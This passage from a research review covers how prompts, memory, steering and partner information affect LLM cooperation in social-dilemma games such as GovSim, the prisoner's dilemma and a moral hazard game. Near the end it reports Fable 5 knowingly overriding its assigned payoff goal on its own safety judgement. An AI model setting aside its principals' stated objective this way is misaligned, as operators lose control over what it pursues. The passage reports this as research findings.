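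In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a lone holdout gets 250 points instead of 200, and everyone gets 100 once contributions stop, so the threshold is (250 − 200) / (250 − 100), or 1/3. Both thresholds, 1/2 and 1/3, equal the welfare weights that make cooperation worthwhile in one round of these games. A player with welfare weight *w* compares the cost of cooperating with *w* times the benefit to others. A selfish player facing grim trigger compares the same cost with δ times the benefit it gets from others, and the thresholds match because the two benefits are equal in these symmetric games. A high enough chance of meeting again can therefore lead a selfish player to cooperate, as enough concern for the partner can in a single round.

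But meeting the threshold only makes stable cooperation possible. As Tewolde and colleagues note, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium however long the game lasts, because neither gains by cooperating alone. A player also needs some reason to think its partner will reciprocate.

### What the prompt has to include

For the calculation, the prompt needs to specify that play continues, how likely another round is, and that the goal is to maximize the total over all rounds. Li and Shirado's prompt described future interaction only as "uncertain", so the model could not determine whether the chance was above the threshold. If the goal is instead to maximize points in the current round, future rounds are irrelevant.

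Tewolde and colleagues told models playing repeated games that there was an 80% chance of another round, that they should maximise their total points, and that the other players would see their moves and might respond. At 80%, a player expects four more rounds, so against grim trigger cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. The average payoff score rose from 0.07 in the one-shot dilemmas to 0.59, where 1 means that everyone cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with reasoning (0.63) and without it (0.65). The models still had the same goal, and the reasons they most often gave for cooperating were their own payoff and the strategic equilibrium. But the rounds really were repeated and each model saw the last three, so we can't attribute the rise to the wording alone.

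Tewolde and colleagues also tried continuation chances of 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation hardly changed. The models may still have taken the number into account, because all three values are well above 1/2 and a selfish player should cooperate at each of them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests a wider range of values for the discount factor, which plays the same role as δ, in a game where models decide whether to pay for a benefit to another player, with gossip about past behaviour. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99, and the trend was especially clear in reasoning-focused models.

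A model can still miscalculate the expected length of a match. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which Gemini faced a 75% chance that the match would *end* after each round. Gemini calculated an average of four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33, and cooperated to protect its future income. With that game's payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperating against grim trigger is worth 4 points and defecting 5.33, so a selfish player should have defected. If the match had really lasted four rounds on average, cooperating would have been worth 12 points and defecting 8. The mistake is good evidence that the written reasoning influenced the choice. It also suggests that stating the expected number of rounds as well as the probability would be an easy way to improve such prompts.

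### A patient personality

A model told about the future may still give it little weight. *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) borrowed a remedy from psychology, based on a personality trait called consideration of future consequences, the extent to which people take distant outcomes into account. Psychologists measure the trait with a questionnaire of twelve statements, of which five describe a person who looks far ahead and seven describe a person who attends only to the present.

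The researchers rewrote these statements as a description of the model. The long-term version described an agent "willing to sacrifice" its "immediate happiness or well-being" for future outcomes, and the short-term version described one that acts "only" on immediate concerns. Neither mentioned other people's welfare. The researchers still told every agent to earn as much reward as possible, and gave it practical hints for avoiding invalid moves, keeping track of a long prompt, and avoiding uncoordinated moves that could do irreversible damage.

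Two agents then played Common Harvest, in which apples grow in two regions with room for five each. At each step, an agent can move, wait or pick an apple worth 5 points. A region regrows one apple with a probability equal to the fraction still there, so four remaining apples give an 80% chance and an empty region never recovers. The game ends after 50 steps or when both regions are empty. The models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, date from 2024 and are not reasoning models, and they were prompted to give their decision directly.

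In 20 runs per condition, agents with the long-term description kept the apples growing longer and collected more together than purely self-interested agents, which were told only to earn as much as possible. Agents with the short-term description were even greedier than the self-interested ones. Adding the practical hints raised the joint reward of the long-term agents by 31 points with Llama (about six apples) and 44 with Qwen (about nine), while the self-interested agents gained 8 points with Llama and lost 1 with Qwen. The long-term description seems to have helped mainly when agents also had the hints.

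Nguyen and colleagues also induced the trait by changing the model's activations directly. They ran the model on the long-term and short-term statements, recorded its activations, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. During play, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations in layers 20 to 60, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged. Larger multiples delayed depletion in both models. Above a certain multiple, however, the Llama agents earned less because they left apples on the trees even when picking them was safe. At the highest multiple, Qwen began to produce text unrelated to the game.

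That failure shows that patience is different from good judgement. An agent that reasoned better about the future would pick as many apples as it could without depleting the tree, whereas the steered agents had become generally reluctant to pick. Patience also offers little protection against a greedy partner, who can take what the patient agent leaves. In mixed groups of nine, the joint reward rose with the number of long-term agents, but that total doesn't show how the reward was divided among them and the other agents.

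### "What if everybody does that?"

In moral philosophy, universalization means considering, before acting, what would happen if everyone did the same. Catching as many fish as possible looks sensible for one fisher but would be disastrous if the whole village did it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on language models in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that later studies have used widely.

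In its fishery scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

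The sustainable threshold is the largest total catch that leaves the stock no smaller next month. With a stock of *h*, a total catch of *x* leaves *h* − *x*, which doubles, so the condition is

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2.

The fishers can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. When the lake holds 60 tons, the limit falls to 30, or 6 each.

Most of the fifteen models fell far short of this. All were non-reasoning models from 2024 or earlier, although the software around them prompted them to reason over several steps. Many groups emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent caught 20 tons when it could have caught 120 over the year. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for all twelve months in only 53% of runs.

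Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, f(t), the resource would shrink the following month. That amount is the limit for the whole group, so each fisher's share is a fifth of it, or 10 tons when the lake is full. On average, groups survived 4 months longer and each agent gained 29 more units of the resource. Efficiency, the catch as a share of the 120 units per agent that perfect management would yield, rose by 24 percentage points, which restates the gain because 29 is 24% of 120.

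These gains are dated, because the models are at least two years old and most were poor at the task. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with several additional models and three runs per set-up. The table gives the average months survived and the average catch per fisher.

| Model | Months, without sentence | Months, with sentence | Catch, without | Catch, with |
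|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 23.3 | 74.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71.3 | 115.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 119.4 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 120.0 | 120.0 |

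The original result still holds. The sentence fully restored cooperation in several middling models but did not help Llama-2, a weak model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo already cooperated almost fully without it, so they had little room to improve. None of these is a reasoning model either.

### A missing calculation or a different motive

The GPT-4o row is the most informative. Without the universalization sentence, its groups survived the full year but were too cautious, catching only 71 tons each. With the sentence, they caught 116 tons each, or 63% more. This is what one would expect if the sentence had just given the model the limit, whereas an appeal to conscience should have reduced the catch or left it unchanged.

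Results from GPT-4o-mini support the same conclusion. Without the sentence, its five agents each took 20 tons in the first month, dividing the lake equally but ignoring regrowth. With the sentence, each took 10 tons every month. The sentence states that number, so they may have copied it without reasoning about what would happen if everyone did the same. The number had much the same effect when it came from another fisher. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished once, then cut its catch after hearing a proposal for a 10-ton limit.

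Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models failed to foresee consequences, and they tested the component skills separately. When a model chose a catch with no group to talk to, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

Inability to calculate can't fully explain the models' failure at the fishery, though. Curvo and colleagues also ran a scenario in which housemates must clear accumulating rubbish, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models, which had ruined the lake within two months, kept the house habitable for all twelve months without any added sentence. Perhaps sharing out chores is so familiar that the models didn't need to work out a limit.

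A reasoning model doesn't need help calculating its expected payoff in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash already had it right, at 2*q* + 1 − *p*, where *p* is its own chance of cooperating and *q* is its partner's. Universalization would have it assume that *q* always equals *p*, which makes the payoff *p* + 1 and cooperating every time the best choice. But this assumption replaces the model's decision rule. Even if universal defection would be bad, a selfish model could still defect on the grounds that its own choice doesn't determine its partner's, unless it has reason to believe that the partner is a copy that will reason identically.

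Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, used GovSim to test a prompt that makes each agent work out what the situation requires. The agent first states whether the work is already divided, then whether the group should converge on a target, split it or take turns, and finally takes the part that fits its role. Total gain was 400, compared with 207 when agents given the same information tried to predict and respond to the others. This is closer to a real test of reasoning about everyone, since the model has to find the division itself.

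Reasoning models still have trouble managing a shared resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests models with thinking enabled in a variant of GovSim. In one of its games, five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, lasted between 7.6 and 10.8 rounds on average, with efficiency between 39% and 62%. These figures don't show how adding the universalization sentence would affect a reasoning model. The sentence probably helps a model that has misjudged how much it can sustainably take, but does little for one that knowingly takes more.

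The patience method also depends on wording. Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-3-70B in scenarios modelled on GovSim, using a direction taken either from the full questionnaire or from a single pair of sentences about preferring long-term or short-term benefits. Runs lasted 7 to 10 rounds with the questionnaire direction, depending on the scenario, and 2 to 4 with the simpler one. Fine-tuning on examples of forward-looking reasoning is a more permanent way to produce the same behaviour.

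### When everyone knows the last round

Both arguments depend on there being future rounds. In the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects because the partner can't retaliate later. Both players can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in the second-to-last round will change the last one. They therefore defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Making the game longer doesn't prevent it if both players know exactly when the game ends and expect each other to be selfish.

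Cooperation in the fishery breaks down in the same way if everyone knows that month twelve is the last. Catching an extra ton in that month doesn't reduce any future catch, so selfish fishers empty the lake and get about a fifth each. Catching an extra ton in month eleven leaves two fewer tons in month twelve, of which the fisher would have received only 0.4. Selfish fishers therefore empty the lake by the end of month eleven, and the same argument then applies to month ten. The universalization sentence doesn't prevent this. Its warning that the stock will shrink next month is still true, but a selfish fisher has no reason to care about the stock after the last month.

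When the end of the game is uncertain, a selfish fisher can gain from restraint. If everyone otherwise keeps to the sustainable limit, taking one extra ton today lowers next month's stock by two tons and each fisher's share by 0.2 tons every month from then on. The fisher should leave that ton in the lake if it expects at least five more months, which requires at least a 5/6 chance each month that the game continues. An 80% chance, which is well above the threshold for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, would be slightly too low here.

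Models don't always defect as much as backward induction implies they should. GPT-4-turbo's fishers in the reproduction took 10 tons each even in month twelve, when emptying the lake would have given each of them another 10. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating only in the last round of Affonso's games, but an appeal to future income can't prevent that kind of end-of-game exploitation.

Not telling models when a game will end helps sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages but did not know when a prisoner's dilemma would end cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid responses, through round fifteen. If they had known that round fifteen was the last, the equilibrium would have been mutual defection in every round. When a model knows that an interaction is ending, as on the final day of a contract, a prompt can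 secure cooperation only by giving the model a reason other than its own future payoff.

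## Changing what the model is shown about the past and its partner

In a repeated game, a selfish player should cooperate only if it expects its partner to reciprocate. A language model bases that expectation on its prompt, which may list earlier moves or describe the partner. Changing this information can change how the model plays even if its goal and payoffs stay the same. Researchers have shortened the list of past rounds, replaced real rounds with invented ones, and told models how similar their partner is to them.

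### Longer records, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* varied how many of the latest rounds a model could see, from none to 80, as copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told the model to maximise its long-run payoff and said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, far above the minimum at which a selfish player can gain by cooperating. The paper tested seven open models from 2023 to 2025 and asked each to write out its reasoning before choosing. Only two of them, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are reasoning models.

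Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2 points, and the other receives it minus 2. The players earn the most in total if both claim 5, but either could then get 6 by claiming 4 instead. In the fourth, called the Trust Game, both players choose at the same time and earn 10 points each if they cooperate or 4 each if they defect. One of the two can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

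The table gives some of the cooperation rates, in percent, by the number of visible rounds.

| Model and game | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
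| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The researchers counted a combination as immune if cooperation stayed at 95% or more and as "cursed" otherwise, so the 18 include some small declines. Cooperation fell in all 18 between two and 80 visible rounds, by more than 30 percentage points in twelve of them but only from 37.8% to 34.8% for Mistral-7B in the Trust Game.

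Hiding all of the past doesn't help. With no visible history, six of the seven models contributed in at most about 11% of public goods decisions, since a player that can't see earlier moves can't reward or punish them. When shown only one past round, Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma and almost never in the other two games. Players that copied the last round would produce this pattern, because the group would continue however it had started.

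A long record doesn't harm cooperation in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated 100% of the time at nearly every record length from one round to 80, so their long records showed almost only cooperation. The researchers suggest that cooperation starts to break down when an occasional defection provokes retaliation. With 80 rounds visible, the defection and the retaliation stay in the prompt long after they would have dropped out of a shorter record.

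The models' written reasoning offers some support. When the number of visible past rounds rose from two to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's use of words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand, while words such as "risk" and "betray" fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. The model seems to have stopped planning to cooperate rather than become more suspicious. But the word counts could be a result of the collapse in cooperation, because a model then has less cooperation to write about. Better evidence is that a small adapter trained on forward-looking reasoning reduced the decline in cooperation.

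Shortening an agent's record of past rounds may let its partners exploit it if they keep their long records. In a public goods group of three GPT-OSS-20B agents, one agent saw two rounds and the other two saw 80. The agent with the short record contributed 37.7% of the time, while the others contributed 5.0% of the time.

### Replacing the past with an invented one

The decline could come from the length of the prompt or from the defections listed in it. To separate the two, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The middle column below, from the main experiment, gives the result when the model saw only two real rounds.

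| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The first and last columns use records of equal length, so the content must explain the difference. The invented rounds also seem to have done more than remove the memory of bad rounds, since all five models cooperated more with the invented history than with a short real one (middle column). Presumably the invented history gave them evidence that their partner was reliable. GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model in this test, still cooperated in barely a third of its decisions.

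The benefit shrank as the history included more real rounds. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 31.6% of the time, and Llama-4-Scout and Gemma each cooperated less than 12% of the time. In a similar test with the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B made the cooperative claim 41.8% of the time when all the invented rounds showed mutual cooperation, but 3.1% of the time when they also included mutual defection.

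### The same record without reasoning

The researchers then repeated the games with an instruction to output only the action. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the Trust Game, compared with 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85.2% of the time in the traveler's dilemma without reasoning and 8.0% with it.

These are the largest gaps for each model, which *The Memory Curse* highlights because some models cooperated fully in the easier games with or without reasoning. Across all 28 combinations at that length, cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17, the same in seven and higher in four. Gemma contributed to the public good in 53.0% of decisions with reasoning and in none without it.

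The two reasoning models gained much less from the instruction. GPT-OSS-20B's largest gain was from 3.4% to 20.6%, in the Trust Game, and GPT-OSS-120B's was from 4.0% to 9.0%, in the public goods game. Their cooperation also still collapsed as the history grew. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6% with two visible rounds to 1.6% with 80. These models normally reason before they answer, so telling them not to explain may not have stopped them from reasoning. The test is therefore weak evidence about models trained to reason, though it is good evidence about models that reason only when asked.

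In the no-reasoning data, Gemma contributed to the public good 79.2% of the time with three visible rounds and never with two or five. Several other models' rates also shift at three rounds, where they resemble the rates with reasoning, so some of the three-round runs may have included reasoning by mistake. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the figures for 80 rounds.

### Before and after post-training

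Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through further training called post-training. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training makes models more sensitive to a long history. They compared three released versions from each of seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and one that had received further training on preferences or rewards. Every model wrote a rationale before choosing.

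Copies of each model version played for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after further training, across six two-choice games. Cooperation fell in all 14 post-trained versions but rose slightly in five of the seven base models.

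Most of the change had appeared by the supervised stage, but the evidence for that stage is limited. It covers only seven model families, and the 95% interval for the extra decline at that stage, about 7 points on average, barely excludes zero. InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern. Its base model lost 7.6 points with the longer history, while its two later versions lost 2.3 and 2.8.

A base model that ignores history isn't necessarily a better cooperator. With 40 visible rounds, the SmolLM2 base model contributed in at least 99.8% of public goods decisions, regardless of how much a contribution returned. But in the traveler's dilemma, which Liu and colleagues analysed separately, it nearly always made one of the lowest, least cooperative claims. The model may have favoured whichever option was listed first. The first option was to cooperate in the two-choice games but to make the lowest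 claim in the traveler's dilemma, at least in the version in *The Memory Curse*.

Base models generally cooperated more than post-trained models, but in the traveler's dilemma they cooperated less. With 40 visible rounds, their claims averaged about 40 on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed claim) to 100 (the highest), compared with 67 after supervised fine-tuning and 62 after further training. Nemotron-Cascade was the only family in which supervised fine-tuning lowered claims, from about 58 to 25.

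Another test suggests that the models' response to history is partly habit. The researchers gave post-trained models saved records from public goods games and told them that the current round was the last. A selfish player should keep the money whatever the record shows. Yet showing the record instead of hiding it lowered contributions by 15.7 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 12.0 points after further training. The effect varied widely between families, especially after the further training.

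Later training can also restore some of the lost cooperation. With 40 rounds visible, Nemotron-Cascade cooperated 38.7% of the time after training on human preferences and 55.9% after the next stage, which rewarded following instructions exactly. The drop in cooperation from the longer history shrank from 19.9 to 11.7 points but remained larger than the base model's 6.4.

### Misreading a partner

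A player also has to work out from the record what kind of partner it faces. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) followed this process sentence by sentence in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from early 2025. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against five scripted strategies. The researchers showed it the last ten rounds, told it there was a 70% chance of another round, and asked which action best served its long-run interest.

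The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the partner's strategy and one about its own next move. The probabilities it assigned to the answers show how its judgement changed as it reasoned.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The probability of the best move, cooperating, fell from 71% before any reasoning to 35% at the end. In almost half of these rounds, the model ended up misidentifying its partner. In 94.6% of those cases, it had identified the partner correctly at some earlier point.

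In one such round, the model was nearly certain that it faced tit-for-tat, but it abandoned this correct answer after rereading one of its own old defections. More often the mistake built up over the game. When the model defects, tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and if this continues, the record fills with mutual defection and the partner looks like one that always defects. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

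Cooperating once would break the cycle. After a mutual defection, the model would get nothing in the next round, but tit-for-tat would then return to cooperation. With a 70% chance of each further round, the expected total is

0 + 0.7 × 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 7.

Continued mutual defection is worth only 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. A partner who really always defected would take advantage of the gesture, but the model would lose just one point.

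The ten-round window is part of the problem, because once it contains only mutual defection, even a perfect reasoner can't distinguish tit-for-tat from constant defection without trying a cooperative move. A longer record could help, because it might include earlier rounds in which the partner returned cooperation. A short, accurate statement that the partner has always copied the model's previous move could also help. The long histories in *The Memory Curse* did not help in most games, perhaps because the models focused on the defections rather than on what had provoked them.

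Correctly identifying a partner's strategy can also reduce cooperation. Against a partner that always cooperated, the model rarely recognised the strategy before reasoning but did so 88% of the time afterwards. Its probability of defecting rose from 27% to 83%. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. In round 14 of another game, once it was sure that its partner would cooperate whatever the model did, it settled on defection in as few as five more sentences.

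The model was following its instructions, because defecting against such a partner earns 5 points a round instead of 3. But accurate information about a generous partner had made exploitation easier. An invented record of mutual cooperation doesn't give the model the same reason to defect, because it never shows the partner cooperating after a defection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one small model, so other reasoning models may respond to their partners differently.

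### Telling a model how similar its partner is

A model can also have reason to cooperate in a one-shot game if it believes its partner will probably make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar they are to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the model takes the score to mean that the partner's move will match its own with probability *p*. If the model cooperates, it gets 2 points when the moves match and nothing otherwise. If it defects, it gets 1 point when they match and 3 otherwise. Its expected payoffs are

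cooperate: 2*p*

defect: *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* > 3/4. At *p* = 0.9, for example, cooperating earns an expected 1.8 points and defecting earns 1.2, so even a model that maximizes only its own expected score would cooperate.

However, the models that did this kind of calculation most often read the score differently, assuming that the partner would make the same choice with the stated probability and would otherwise defect, as a selfish player would. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting always 1, so the threshold is only 1/2. The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is about 0.71 under the earlier reading and 0.33 under this one.

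Six models behaved broadly as these calculations predict. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B all reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched sharply, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps. Each step had only ten samples, so the exact switching points are uncertain.

The other three models did not follow the pattern:

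- **GPT-5.4 mini** defected at every level, including 100%. It tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, then fell back to zero as similarity rose further. The calculation can't explain this, because the advantage of cooperating, 4*p* − 3 in the first version, grows with *p*.
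- **GPT-4o**, the oldest of the nine, chose almost at random throughout, with only a slow rise.

GPT-5.4 mini's choice is defensible. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose based on what its action causes. One player's move doesn't cause the other's, so defection remains better even against a near-copy. Under evidential decision theory, the agent also considers what its choice indicates about the partner's choice, which can favor cooperation. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, so more careful reasoning won't necessarily lead every model to cooperate.

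More reasoning seems to help the models that do use the signal. Their choices generally shifted with the payoffs as the researchers' formal model predicted, and matched its predictions more closely at higher reasoning effort. The formal model uses the second reading of similarity, in which the partner may change its choice along with the player. Greater effort should therefore produce more cooperation above the threshold and less below it. Showing these models the signal is a better fix than switching reasoning off, because they cooperate as a result of their calculations.

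The models' written explanations fit this account. Nearly all of them referred to the model's own payoff, and few mentioned the group's welfare. As similarity rose, more of them included the argument that two players who think alike will reach the same answer.

But not all the cooperation came from calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the researchers mentioned a similarity score but told them it was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same relationship in terms of differences instead of similarities. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

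### True information and edited records

A similarity score helps a model only if it predicts what the partner will do. If a model is told that its partner is 90% similar and it cooperates, but the partner always defects, the model gets nothing instead of the 1 point it would have got by defecting. A selfish partner would therefore benefit from exaggerating the similarity. Letting models judge similarity themselves may not prevent this. When models compared their own answers and reasoning with a partner's, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar and then cooperated more reliably. Because they give high ratings so readily, the ratings are poor protection against a partner that sounds similar but acts differently.

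Editing the past creates a more direct risk that the model may cooperate with a constant defector. Suppose a partner has defected for 80 rounds and someone replaces the first 78 with mutual cooperation. The edited record shows a dependable partner with two recent lapses, so forgiving them might seem sensible. The replacement experiments couldn't detect this problem because each model played only copies of itself that were shown the same kind of edited record.

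Showing only the last two real rounds also leaves out most of the past, but both of the partner's defections remain visible. Tit-for-tat is still possible because it needs only the latest move, but two rounds aren't enough to distinguish a partner that has long defected from one that has just started. An accurate count of the partner's past moves could supply that information without listing every round, although it wouldn't show who had defected first.

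Using real rounds instead of an invented history also produces a smaller gain in cooperation. In the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated about half the time with two real rounds and nearly always with the invented history. The lower rate is probably better for an agent that may meet real defectors, because the extra cooperation depends on false beliefs about what the partner did.

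## Cooperative prompts found by automatic search

Researchers can use a program to search for a cooperative prompt instead of writing one by hand. The program looks for prompts that raise a chosen score, and in a social dilemma the choice of score largely decides the result. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a search that scores each prompt by the player's own payoff should find a prompt that makes the model defect. A score based on the group's total payoff should favour cooperation only if cooperating is the best way to raise that total.

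### How a prompt optimiser works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that rewrites a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that hold the best score on many individual tasks.
2. Run the model on a few training tasks and record its reasoning, actions and scores, along with any written feedback.
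3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and proposes new instructions.
4. Run the new prompt on the same tasks and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, score it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the prompt with the best average validation score. Across six tasks, which included mathematics and question answering but no social dilemmas, GEPA beat the reinforcement learning method GRPO by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts.

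Changing one agent's prompt also changes the conditions the other agents face. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) revises one agent's prompt at a time while holding the rest fixed, and keeps the original set of prompts unless the new set does better on validation. A search like this could miss a cooperative arrangement that improves results only when several agents' prompts change at once.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

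Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game in which one agent can pay to uncover a danger that threatens another. (Moral hazard is the economists' term for the problem that arises when effort is costly and others can't observe it.) In the basic version, two agents each own a case with four options. Both agents can see how much utility each option offers, but one option in each case is secretly unsafe. An episode then runs as follows:

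1. **Work.** Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, such as which option has the lowest utility, and earns 0.35, or pays 0.10 for a query that reveals the unsafe option in the other agent's case.
2. **Note.** An agent that queried can post an anonymous warning.
3. **Final choice.** Each agent picks an option in its own case. The safe option with the highest utility earns 0.15, and if both agents pick correctly, each gets another 0.50.

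In one example, the first agent's options have utilities of 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe. The second agent pays to find this out and posts a warning, so the first agent takes the option worth 8.

The table gives an agent's payoff if both agents pass on what they learn, heed warnings, and choose wrongly without one.

| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
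| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

With these payoffs, querying is the better choice for an agent that is more than 90% sure its partner will query too. The standard version is therefore a risky coordination game, not strictly a social dilemma. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30.

Malenfant tested 14 open models and four closed ones from 2026. At the standard cost, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always queried and every team succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time, and 77.8% of its teams succeeded. The corresponding figures were 51.1% and 22.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and 26.7% and zero for Anthropic's Fable 5. When the cost rose to 0.20, which makes the game a true dilemma, Sol still queried 77.8% of the time and Opus 53.3%. Two small reasoning models, OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, almost never queried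 and often failed to give a valid answer. A longer output limit reduced those failures but produced no team successes.

### Understanding the payoffs and paying anyway

An agent might refuse to query because it is selfish, because it doubts its partner, or because it has misread the payoffs. To separate these, Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to team success and a local answer always led to failure. The prompt gave the model the goal of maximising its own payoff. Malenfant then varied the query cost, *k*, and the model's share of the team reward, α. The two agents' team rewards add up to 1, so querying changes the model's own payoff by

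α − 0.35 − *k*.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, a selfish agent should query only if its share is above 0.45. Each model made 3,015 decisions and answered 1,005 questions about which action paid it more.

| Model | Payoff questions correct | Queries when privately costly | Queries when privately better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 99.7% | 0% | 99.4% |
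| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 70.2% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |

Misunderstanding can't explain these differences. Sol and Nemotron followed the goal they had been given, while Fable knowingly overrode it. One of Fable's stated reasons was "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain", but the gain was not always tiny. Even with no share of the team reward and a cost of 0.40, Fable queried more than half the time, giving up 0.75 so that its partner could gain 1.15. That implies a welfare weight above about 0.65.

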